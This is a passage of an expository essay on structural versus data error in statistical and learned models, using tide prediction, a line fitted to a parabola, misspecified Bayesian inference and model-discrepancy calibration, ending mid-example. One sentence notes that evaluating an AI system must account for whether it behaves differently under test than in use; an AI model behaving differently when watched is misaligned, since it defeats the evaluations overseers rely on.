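# Structural Model Error and Data Error in Evaluating Learned Systems

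## What structural error and data error are

A model maps inputs to predictions, such as a date to the height of the tide, or this morning's weather to next week's. Data error comes from the observations used to build the model, which may be few, noisy, biased or missing the conditions that matter. Structural error occurs when the model's form leaves out or misstates something that the real system does, so some error remains even at the best possible settings. Collecting more data fixes some data error but does not by itself fix structural error, though it may help someone notice it.

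The distinction matters for learned systems (programs whose parameters come from fitting to large amounts of data) because people use data to build them and then more data to evaluate them.

### Form, parameters and starting state

A model's form is its equations or architecture and its choice of inputs. Its parameters are the numbers in that form that modelers fit to observations. A model that runs forward in time also has a starting state, the values from which a run begins.

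Tide prediction is a clean case. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) predicts the tide at a harbour by adding up 37 cosine curves, one for each of the astronomical cycles that normally have the greatest effect. Slightly simplified, the formula in NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* is

$$h(t) = H_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{37} H_i \cos(a_i t - \phi_i)$$

Here $h$ is the height of the water at time $t$, $H_0$ is the mean level, and $a_i$ is the speed of cycle $i$, which is known from astronomy. $H_i$ and $\phi_i$ are the size and timing of that cycle's effect at this harbour. The sum of cosines is the form, and the constants $H_i$ and $\phi_i$ are parameters, which can be found only from gauge readings in the harbour. NOAA uses at least 30 days of readings, and needs a year to observe all 37 cycles directly. Ocean Motion's *Observing and Predicting Tides Background* recommends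 18.6 years of readings for the best predictions, because that period covers most of the relevant arrangements of Earth, Moon and Sun.

Any part can contain an error. If $H_i$ is wrong, the tide table is off by a few centimetres in a regular rhythm. A tide table needs no starting state, since the date fixes everything, but a weather model computes tomorrow's atmosphere from today's, so a wrong air pressure over the Atlantic this morning will spoil the forecast even if the equations are perfect. (Forecasters keep correcting the starting state with new observations, which they call data assimilation.) The form can also be wrong because it leaves something out. NOAA states that its tide predictions do not include storm surge or sea level rise. The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Overview* defines surge as the rise a storm produces above the predicted astronomical tide, so the tide formula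 excludes surge by definition.

A port with a tide table of this kind might have forty years of gauge readings, all taken on calm days. Each reading has a random error of about 10 cm. Averaging 100 readings reduces the error in the mean level to about 1 cm, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 1 mm. The table's constants become very accurate, but when a storm raises the water in the harbour by two metres, the table is still wrong by two metres, as it would have been in its first year.

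The clerk has two problems that are easy to confuse. The formula has no term for wind or air pressure, and the readings contain no storms. The clerk has to fix both, because readings from calm days can't determine the coefficient of a new wind term. Adding storm readings while keeping the old formula would only shift its constants towards a compromise, since no sum of astronomical cycles can follow a particular storm.

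Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the omission as an explicit quantity:

$$y^{\text{true}}(x) = f(x, \theta^*) + \delta(x)$$

The discrepancy term $\delta$ is the difference between reality and the model $f$ run at its correct parameter values $\theta^*$. At the imaginary port, $\delta$ is zero on calm days and two metres on the day of the storm. A working simulation also has errors from parameters that differ from $\theta^*$ and from the grids and time steps that a computer needs. Smyl cautions that these parts of the total error can be confounded, in which case the data determine only certain combinations of them.

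### Four kinds of data error

The simplest data error is having too few observations. For example, three weeks of gauge readings cannot separate cycles that take a month to drift out of phase, but collecting readings for longer solves the problem.

The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random noise as the component of error that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement. People generally assume it averages to zero, in which case averaging $n$ independent readings reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

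Systematic bias, by contrast, stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. If a gauge always reads 5 cm too high, averaging ten thousand readings gives a very precise estimate of the wrong level. Anyone who knows about the offset can subtract it, but detecting it requires information from outside the gauge.

Missing coverage is the clerk's problem with storms. The readings are plentiful and accurate, but they come from calm days, and adding more readings from calm days does not help.

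More data of the same kind reduces scarcity and noise, but not bias or missing coverage. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually well-measured example of bias. It compares three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The largest survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 its estimate of uptake was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. An online panel of about 1,000 people, built from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points. Because the official counts also contain errors, the paper repeats the analysis assuming they are wrong by 5 and by 10 per cent.

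They split the error of a survey average into three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

$N$ is the population size, $n$ the number of responses, $\sigma$ the spread of the answers, and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. For roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32 and $\sigma$ is about 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce the 17-point error. A simple random sample of ten people has a typical error of about 16 points, which is why Bradley and colleagues could say the giant survey was about as accurate as one. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond by some fixed ratio, recruiting more people the same way leaves the bias unchanged and narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various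 estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 per cent and one with 2,700 had 14 per cent.

### Splitting the total error

Learning theory, the mathematics of fitting functions to data, has an exact version of the split. Take the family $\mathcal{F}$ of all the functions that a form allows, one for each setting of its parameters. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a function $f$ on new cases. Write $f_n$ for the member somebody has fitted to $n$ observations, $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the best member of the family, and $f_{\text{Bayes}}$ for the best predictor of any form at all from a stated list of inputs. Rearranging the formula in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives

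$$R(f_n) = \underbrace{R(f_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R(f_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{structural}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The textbook name for the middle part is approximation error. Estimation error is the gap between the fitted model and the best model in its family.

For example, suppose $y = x^2$ plus noise of variance 0.04, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we fit a straight line. The best straight line is flat, at $y = 1/3$. In mean squared error, the irreducible part is 0.04 and the structural part is about 0.089. The estimation part is about 0.003 with 100 observations and about 0.00003 with 10,000. Collecting more than 100 observations can therefore reduce the error by only about 0.003, and it doesn't reduce the structural part, which is the largest.

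As the family grows richer, approximation error falls, but estimation error may rise because the best member becomes harder to find with limited data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) restates this classical result. Many readers will know it as the trade-off between bias and variance, though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the two pairs are qualitatively similar but not identical.

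Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, add a source of error that matters for neural networks. Training may stop short of the best fit to the data, and two runs on the same data may produce different models. Better optimisation reduces this error. The three-part formula also assumes that the observations and the new cases come from the same source, so it does not account for a biased gauge or missing storms.

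### Overfitting, randomness and distribution shift

Overfitting is close to the opposite of structural error. If you fit a polynomial of degree 20 to 25 noisy points from the parabola above, the curve will fit the noise. The polynomial family contains the true curve, so the structural error is zero and all the excess error is estimation error, which more data can remove.

Irreducible randomness is harder to separate because it depends on the list of inputs. If time is the only input, surge is randomness, since no function of time predicts it. Once the list includes wind and air pressure, surge is a structural error of any formula that ignores them. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the practical rule that more samples reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, while measuring more features of each sample reduces the apparent randomness. The sensible list includes whatever a forecaster could measure,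 even if the clerk did not record it, and on that reading surge is structural. Haußmann and colleagues give a die roll as an example of randomness that a sufficiently detailed model would remove, and radioactive decay as an example of randomness that no model would remove, according to standard quantum mechanics.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the straight line's 0.089. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some call it irreducible uncertainty because infinite data would not reduce it, while others reject that label because a better family of models would. The disagreement arises from using only two categories, and it mostly goes away when structural error has its own.

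Distribution shift means that the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which its data were collected. If the port dredges its channel, the tides change and the old constants become inaccurate, but the formula is still sound and a year of new readings will correct the constants. Shift can also expose a structural error that had been harmless, as when a pilot in winter uses a tide table that had worked for summer ferries.

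### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

Physicists have a stricter definition of a wrong model. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters makes it equal to the whole process that generated the data, including hidden variables and causal structure as well as the pattern of observations.

They sort the failures into four categories, all of which can be illustrated with the port. A structural failure is missing or wrong physics, such as leaving out the wind. A numerical failure comes from approximation in the computation, as when the user draws straight lines between the table's hourly heights. A distributional failure is a wrong statistical assumption, such as assuming that gauge errors follow a bell curve when the wake of a passing ship occasionally throws a reading far off. An observational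 failure comes from the instrument or from selection, such as a clogged gauge or a clerk who skips readings during storms. This last category overlaps with data error. A bad gauge is a data error if the model is only the tide formula, but a model error if the model also describes how the gauge behaves.

Under the strict definition, a model can reproduce every observed distribution and still be misspecified if it does so through the wrong process. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. Suppose the port's storms had always come in the second week of January, each raising the water by the same two metres, and somebody added a term for that week to the table. The table would then match every recorded level, including the surges, without representing wind. Its measured structural error would be zero until a storm came at another time of year.

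### Two models that can be wrong

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe the path from theory to data as a chain of models, any of which can be misspecified. A learned model adds a link to this chain, as they note, and evaluating the learned system adds another.

Suppose the port buys a learned system that forecasts water levels. The system's model of the world is whatever relation between date, weather and water level training has fixed in its parameters. The harbour master tests the system on 1,000 days, finds an average error of 4 cm, and tells pilots to trust it to within 10 cm. That advice rests on a second model, the evaluator's model, which consists of the assumptions that turn test results into a claim about how the system will behave in use. One of these assumptions is that the coming days will resemble the test days.

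Either model can fail without the other. The forecaster may handle surge correctly while the test contains no storms, which leaves the harbour master's claim true but unsupported. Or the evaluator may test on plenty of storms and accurately measure a bad forecaster that does not respond to wind. If both models leave out storms, 10,000 more calm test days will make the 4 cm figure more precise, but the advice will be as dangerous as before. For an AI system that answers questions or writes software, the evaluator's model also has to cover whether the system behaves the same way under test as in use. If its form leaves this out, the evaluator's model has a structural error.

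### Which observations help

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the range of inputs and the learner has the capacity to approximate the truth. These conditions rule out missing coverage and structural error.

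*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition fails even for a correctly specified model. In its example, someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. Observations from source A are fresh coin flips unrelated to the hidden one, while an observation from source B reveals the hidden result. All the training data come from A, and the task is to predict what B will show. After a million observations from A, the forecaster still has exactly one bit of uncertainty, the same as at the start, but a single observation from B would remove it. If a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from B, the forecaster needs on the order of $1/\eta$ observations to reduce its uncertainty much.

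Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of the available kind could distinguish two explanations. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the ways one may collect data. The same holds for errors, so the question about a faulty model is which of its errors more observations can remove, and what kind of observations that would take.

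## What a wrong model learns from unlimited data

As a model with the wrong form is fitted to more and more data from the same source, estimation error shrinks towards zero and the fitted parameters usually settle on definite values. These values bring the model as close to the real process as its form permits, on a particular measure of closeness. Statisticians call them pseudo-true values, because no parameter setting can make a misspecified model true. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the influence of a poor starting guess but generally do not correct a wrong form.

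### Why likelihood leads to the closest member

Most statistical fitting uses the likelihood. The likelihood of a parameter value $\theta$ is the probability (or probability density) $p_\theta$ that the model with parameter $\theta$ assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood picks the value with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which spreads weight over the possible values, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Rescaling the result gives the posterior, which holds the weights updated on the data.

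The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a real process $p_0$ and a model $p_\theta$ it is

$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = E[\log p_0(Y)] - E[\log p_\theta(Y)]$$

where both averages run over observations $Y$ from the real process. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For example, a model on which a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.32 bits per toss from a fair coin. The lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) use the same split into two terms, and the useful thing about it is that the first term doesn't contain $\theta$.

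For $n$ independent observations, the log-likelihood divided by $n$ is the average of $\log p_\theta(y_i)$. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches $E[\log p_\theta(Y)]$, the second term of $D$. The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so with enough data the value of $\theta$ that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes $D$. This argument doesn't require $p_0$ to belong to the family. The fit finds the member closest to $p_0$, which is $p_0$ itself, with $D = 0$, if the family contains it. Otherwise, the smallest $D$ is positive.

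The posterior also concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest divergence from the truth. The log posterior odds between two values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ grow roughly as $n$ times the difference between their divergences, so any value with a larger divergence loses weight exponentially fast.

This sketch skips some conditions, such as the need for the averages to converge uniformly across parameter values. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave a unified treatment for maximum likelihood and credited Berk and Huber with independently being the first to ask whether a wrong model's estimates converge. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the Bayesian case and found that the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values. If that set contains more than one point, the posterior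 need not converge.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the complication with a coin. The coin is fair, but the model allows only two values for the probability of heads, 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Both are wrong by the same 0.32 bits, but each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four. After 10,000 tosses, the surplus of heads or tails exceeds 100 in about a third of runs, and the odds in favour of one value are then more than $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, to one. If the tosses continue, the surplus will eventually change sign and the near-certainty will switch to the other value.

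Ties like this are unusual. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates on a single point even when the model is wrong. The next example has one best answer.

### A line fitted to a parabola

Let $y = x^2$ exactly, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fit a straight line $a + bx$ plus bell-curve noise. There is no measurement error here, so everything left over at the end is structural. For bell-curve noise, the negative log-likelihood is the sum of squared errors times a constant, plus a term that involves only the noise variance. The closest line is therefore the least-squares line. (With no noise in the data the first term of $D$ is infinite, so strictly one maximises $E[\log p_\theta(Y)]$ alone, which gives the same line.)

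The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are $1/12$, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the averages, $1/2$ for $x$ and $1/3$ for $x^2$, which makes the intercept $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. The best line is

$$\hat{y} = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Its error at each point $x$ is $x^2 - x + 1/6$, and its mean squared error is $1/180$, or about 0.0056. Fitting the line to $n$ points adds estimation error, which is about $1/(70n)$ for large $n$.

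| Observations | Estimation error | Structural error | Total mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.00556 | 0.00570 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000014 | 0.00556 | 0.00556 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000014 | 0.00556 | 0.00556 |

By 100 observations the estimation error is already only a fortieth of the floor, and the next 999,900 observations buy almost nothing.

At $x = 2$, where there are no data, the line gives 1.83 and the truth is 4. If we collect more data so that $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line becomes $2x - 2/3$, which gives a much closer 3.33 at $x = 2$. But between 0 and 1 its mean squared error is 0.089, sixteen times that of the old line. The new data improve the fit near $x = 2$ at the expense of the fit between 0 and 1, and only adding an $x^2$ term would let the model fit both regions well.

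So the best-fitting value in a wrong model depends partly on where the observations came from. The best line for the same parabola was flat when $x$ ran from −1 to 1, but it has a slope of 1 on the range from 0 to 1 and a slope of 2 on the range from 0 to 2. Each line is correct in the sense that it minimizes the mean squared error for its own mixture of inputs.

The evaluator's model can have this problem too. Suppose an evaluator assumes that an AI system has a single failure rate, but the system fails on 1 per cent of routine requests and 30 per cent of unusual ones. If a tenth of the test requests are unusual, the estimate converges to 3.9 per cent as the number of test requests grows. But if half of the requests in use are unusual, the system will fail on 15.5 per cent of requests.

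The fit also depends on the measure of closeness. Jewson points out that the negative log-likelihood goes to infinity as the probability a model gives to an observation goes to zero, so a few observations that the model treats as nearly impossible can dominate the fit. If the port's tide formula assumes bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a two-metre storm surge is 20 standard deviations out, and one such reading counts as much in the fit as about 400 calm ones. Statisticians have devised other measures that limit the influence of such readings. Most of these still lead to the true value if the model is correct, though less efficiently, but if the model is wrong they lead to a different wrong value than the likelihood does.

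### Why the confidence grows anyway

The standard formulas for uncertainty describe only estimation error, so the usual output doesn't show any of this. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that, under conditions close to the usual ones, the posterior of a misspecified model still approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the model is wrong, that estimate converges to the best-fitting wrong value rather than the true value.

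The width is usually wrong as well. A 95 per cent interval is supposed to contain its target in 95 per cent of repeated samples, a property that statisticians call coverage. Two matrices decide whether it does. One, $V$, measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around its peak. The other, $J$, measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at that peak varies from one observation to the next. Kleijn and van der Vaart compare

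$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} \qquad \text{actual covariance of the estimate} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}$$

$V$ and $J$ are equal in a correctly specified model, so the two formulas agree, but they generally differ in a misspecified one. Statisticians call the formula on the right the sandwich because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.

In a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a model assumes that readings have a standard deviation of 1 when the real standard deviation is $\sigma$. The estimated mean converges to the true mean, but the interval around it is $1/\sigma$ times the correct width. If the clerk at the port assumes a standard deviation of 10 cm and the real one is 20 cm, the clerk's 95 per cent intervals will contain the mean level about 67 per cent of the time. If the real one is 5 cm, they will contain it almost always. Depending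 on $\sigma$, coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that coverage can also be too low or too high in hierarchical models, where each group in the data has its own parameters.

For the line and the parabola, the ordinary formula gives the slope a variance of $1/(15n)$. The sandwich formula gives $11/(105n)$, which is larger by a factor of $11/7$. The ordinary formula gives a smaller variance because it assumes errors of the same size everywhere, while the line's errors are largest at the two ends of the range, where points have the most leverage on the slope. A nominal 95 per cent interval based on the ordinary formula therefore covers the slope only about 88 per cent of the time, and a larger $n$ doesn't improve this coverage.

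White showed that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification and supplied replacements that remain valid. An interval built on the sandwich variance restores 95 per cent coverage, but of the slope of the best line. With 10,000 observations, the sandwich interval for the height of that line at $x = 2$ runs from about 1.82 to 1.84, while the height of the parabola there is 4.

For that reason, some statisticians think people make too much of the sandwich correction. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) argues that if a model is nearly correct, so are its usual standard errors, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich gives a trustworthy interval around a number that may not be what anybody wanted. That seems right, though some people do want the best line, for instance as a summary of the average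 trend between 0 and 1.

Since the two matrices agree in a correct model, a clear difference between their estimates is evidence of misspecification. White built tests on the properties of these quantities. In the line example, the ratio stays at $11/7$ as $n$ grows, while the uncertainty about it shrinks. More data therefore make the misspecification easier to detect with this check, although they don't correct it.

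### When Bayesian regression does worse than expected

The discussion so far has assumed that the posterior reaches the closest member in reasonable time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that it reaches that member even in some models with infinitely many parameters. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that such theorems need much stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models, and they built a simple regression problem in which the posterior goes badly wrong.

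Their model predicts $y$ from up to 50 input variables, with a prior over how many of them to use. Only four actually matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The model's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. For each data point, the experimenters toss a fair coin. On tails they draw the inputs at random and add noise with a variance of $1/20$. On heads they set every input and $y$ to exactly zero. About half of the data are therefore noise-free points on the function that the regression should find, so one would expect them to be harmless.

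The closest member of the family has the right four variables, the right coefficients, and a noise variance of $1/40$, the average over the two kinds of point. Standard Bayesian regression took a long time to find it. Posterior weight shifted onto larger and larger sets of variables, and the predictions were overconfident, with a squared error over the first 100 observations about three times that of the closest member. The method recovered with very large samples, but this took far longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with the same noise at every point, so that the model was correct, standard Bayes did very well, and the extra variables made no difference.

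This fits with the argument about likelihood because a Bayesian prediction averages over all the members that still have weight, and the average needn't resemble any of them. A collection of wiggly functions that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere gives narrow predictions at zero and wide ones elsewhere, which is presumably how the average approximates the uneven noise that no single member can represent. The average scores well on log-likelihood for that reason, but its squared error is poor because the individual functions fit the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore distinguish benign misspecification, where the posterior concentrates near one member, from bad misspecification, where over a range of sample sizes it does not.

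Their remedy is to let the data count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\text{posterior} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

Standard Bayes has $\eta = 1$, and at $\eta = 0$ the model learns nothing. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values from 1 down to $1/256$. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log-loss on each next observation for a member drawn at random from the current posterior. It then keeps the $\eta$ with the smallest total loss. Scoring single members instead of their average penalises a posterior whose members disagree. Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian criterion, which scores the average, failed in the same experiments.

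SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. With the wrong model, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as with the correct model. This is expected when half of the points carry almost no information.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up evilly chosen and leave the frequency of such failures in practice to further study. They suspect that standard Bayes would never recover with infinitely many candidate variables, but their experiments can't prove it. Several other standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe trouble with these data, so the problem isn't only Bayesian.

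Jewson describes several ways of setting a reduced learning rate, some of which aim directly at correct coverage, but notes that a single rate cannot in general give every parameter the right uncertainty. In the example of the line and the parabola, the slope's posterior has the sandwich width only at $\eta = 7/11$, while the posterior for the line's height at $x = 1/2$ already has the right width at $\eta = 1$. Even a perfectly chosen rate only helps the fit reach the closest member, and the floor of $1/180$ remains.

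### What the closest wrong model is good for

Arguably, none of this matters much in practice. All models are wrong somewhere, and the closest wrong model may predict very well where the data lie. Between 0 and 1, the line $x - 1/6$ has a typical error of 0.075, and its error never exceeds 0.167. That is accurate enough for many purposes, and the line is easier to fit and explain than whatever might replace it.

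Grünwald and van Ommen make this answer precise for linear models with normally distributed noise. The member with the smallest divergence also has the smallest squared prediction error, and its fitted noise variance equals its actual mean squared error, so it correctly estimates how well it predicts. For the parabola, the fitted variance converges to $1/180$. This is exactly the model's average squared error on new points from the same range, even though the true noise variance is zero.

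I think the answer succeeds for that use and little else, because the guarantee covers only the average error over the same mixture of inputs. At $x = 2$ the error is 2.17, nearly thirty times the typical error. Even inside the range, the line is always too low near $x = 1$, by about 0.167, and the fitted variance does not show that the errors there all have the same sign. The line also gives the wrong rate of change at $x = 0$, where its slope is 1 and the parabola's is 0. So anyone who claims that a learned system is accurate enough should state which inputs and which question the claim covers.

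### When the instrument decays

More data can also lead to a confident wrong answer when the form of the model is fine. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, simulated an instrument that slowly loses its calibration while somebody uses it to measure a constant quantity. Each reading is

$$y_t = \theta + \varepsilon_t + b_t$$

where the true value $\theta$ is 0, the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 1, and the bias $b_t$ grows by 0.002 with every reading. The analysis is standard Bayesian updating that takes the bias to be zero.

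After $n$ readings the average bias is about $0.001n$, while random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The expected error is therefore smallest after about 80 readings and then grows. After 1,000 readings the estimate is about 1.0 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.03, so the true value is more than thirty standard deviations away. In a control run without drift, the error fell as data accumulated. A bias that wandered at random also made the estimate inaccurate, and using only the latest 200 readings did not fix the problem.

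The drift in Zhang and Li's experiment can be detected from the data, although they claim that no check on the data themselves could do so. They report that the residuals, the differences between the readings and the final estimate, have a mean near zero and a reasonable variance. But residuals from a fitted average always have a mean near zero, and plotting 1,000 of them in order of time would show them climbing from about −1 to about +1. The proposition that Zhang and Li prove is for a somewhat different case, in which the long-run average of the bias settles at some value and the estimate converges to the truth plus that average. In the main experiment the bias grows forever, so its average has no limit and the estimate never converges. Zhang and Li do describe their set-up as a worst case, and add that real drift may be partly observable or average out.

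Their point is much stronger when the measured quantity could itself be changing. If the port's gauge stands on a pier that sinks by 2 mm a year, its readings rise by 2 mm a year, exactly as they would if the pier were steady and the sea were rising at that rate. This is a failure of identifiability, because we could not tell the two apart with any number of readings from that gauge. Surveying the pier's height against solid ground once a year would settle it.

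The simulated bias $b_t$ is data error, like the error from the port's bad gauge, because the quantity is constant, as assumed. Recalibrating the instrument makes the old formula work again, and its estimate improves with every reading. Better data would not fix the line's error, because its measurements of the parabola were already perfect.

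## When a fitted parameter hides a missing mechanism

Anyone can see on a plot that the straight line misses the parabola. A missing mechanism can do more harm when one of the model's parameters compensates for it, because the predictions then look fine while the parameter is wrong.

Suppose a steady onshore wind blew throughout the port's gauge record and raised the water by 8 cm. The tide formula has no wind term, so the fit adds the 8 cm to the mean level $H_0$. The tide table is accurate while the wind lasts, but its predictions are 8 cm too high once the wind drops. An engineer who takes $H_0$ for the real mean level, perhaps to compare it with that of a port further along the coast, also overestimates it by 8 cm.

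This is a failure of identifiability, like the gauge on the sinking pier. A parameter is identifiable if any two of its values imply different probability distributions for the data. Here, a mean level of 200 cm with a wind effect of 8 cm implies exactly the same readings as a mean level of 208 cm with no wind effect. $H_0$ is still identifiable within the clerk's own formula, because that formula contains no wind effect to confuse it with. The ambiguity appears only when we consider that the formula may be incomplete.

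### A machine with friction

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed writing that admission into the statistics. In its simplest form, their formula for an observation $z_i$ made at input $x_i$ is

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

This matches Smyl's formula, except that $\eta$ denotes the model and an added term $\varepsilon_i$ represents measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta$ is an unknown function that the analyst estimates together with $\theta$, which requires a prior over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which spreads probability over smooth curves and has settings for how large and how wiggly they tend to be.

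Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tried this on an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the model of it does not:

$$\text{machine: } \zeta(x) = \frac{\theta x}{1 + x/20} \qquad\qquad \text{model: } \eta(x,\theta) = \theta x$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency without friction, and its true value is 0.65. Someone might want to know $\theta$ itself, for instance to work out how much a better lubricant could raise the machine's efficiency.

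Now fit the model without a discrepancy term to readings spaced evenly between $x = 0.2$ and $x = 4$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. If we treat the noise level as known and start from a flat prior, typical data give these posteriors for $\theta$:

| Readings | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from the true value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.563 | 0.0012 | about 70 |
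| 31 | 0.565 | 0.0008 | about 110 |
| 61 | 0.565 | 0.0005 | about 160 |

The estimate converges to the value that fits best, even though it is wrong, as expected from the limit theorem for misspecified models. This value includes the average effect of friction over the range of the readings. Within that range, the fitted line is never off by more than about 0.1 for work of up to 2.2, which many users would accept. A plot of the residuals would show a clear bend with noise this small, but probably not with noise ten times larger and only 11 readings. The error grows outside the range. At $x = 6$, the line gives 3.4, while the machine does 3.0.

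### What a discrepancy term needs

Adding a vague discrepancy term $\delta$ to correct the model leaves $\theta$ unidentifiable. For any value $\theta'$, the curve $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \theta' x$ makes the model plus its discrepancy agree with the machine exactly. Even unlimited readings would determine only the sum $\theta x + \delta(x)$ over the range of the data, and the split between the two terms would depend on the prior on $\delta$. A prior that favours small corrections favours values of $\theta$ near 0.565, the slope of the best-fitting line, because that line by construction leaves the least to correct. The posterior becomes wider, which better reflects the uncertainty about $\theta$, but there is no particular reason for it to centre on 0.65.

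Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found much the same. Their predictions within the range of the data were correct with a vague discrepancy term, but they recovered the true efficiency only when the prior included realistic knowledge about the discrepancy.

In this example, simple physics constrains the correction. A machine that gets no effort does no work, so $\delta(0) = 0$. If the share of work lost to friction also approaches zero as effort does, then the slope of $\delta$ at zero is zero. The slope of the machine's curve at $x = 0$ must then be $\theta$, which lets us separate $\theta$ from the correction. The simplest correction with both properties is $\delta(x) = -cx^2$. Fitting $\theta$ and $c$ together to 61 readings gives an efficiency of about 0.642 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The error has shrunk by a factor of ten, but it is still nearly four standard deviations because the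 real friction isn't exactly quadratic. Even a good guess about the form of a missing mechanism can therefore leave the interval too narrow.

Someone who only needs to predict the work done at efforts between 0.2 and 4 can use the vague discrepancy term and ignore $\theta$, but the lubricant engineer needs to know $\theta$.

### A pendulum that loses its swing

In the machine example, an analyst could write down the effect of friction. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, tried to learn the discrepancy from data instead. They use neural networks trained on many simulated examples, each paired with the parameters that produced it, to infer the parameters of a new observation. These networks tend to be overconfident when the simulator leaves something out, so the method adds an error model to the simulator's output.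 The error model is a bell-curve spread whose size and shape they fit to 10,000 unlabelled real observations, meaning observations whose true parameters are unknown.

This often works. One of their tests uses an epidemic simulator whose only error is that it omits a delay in the "real" data, where 5 per cent of weekend infections go unrecorded until Monday. They score calibration so that 0 is good and negative values mean overconfidence. If the score averages evenly over all confidence levels, the worst possible value is −0.5, for intervals that never contain the truth. An ordinary network scored −0.45, and the better of their two versions scored 0.05. The delay distorts the six numbers that summarise the epidemic, and changing the infection and recovery rates doesn't reproduce that distortion well. The fitted error model put nearly all of its variance on two of those numbers, so the inference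 relied on the other four.

A test with a pendulum went much worse. The simulator and the real pendulum follow

$$\text{simulator: } A\cos(\omega_0 t + \phi) \qquad\qquad \text{real: } A\,e^{-0.1t}\cos(\omega_0 t + \phi)$$

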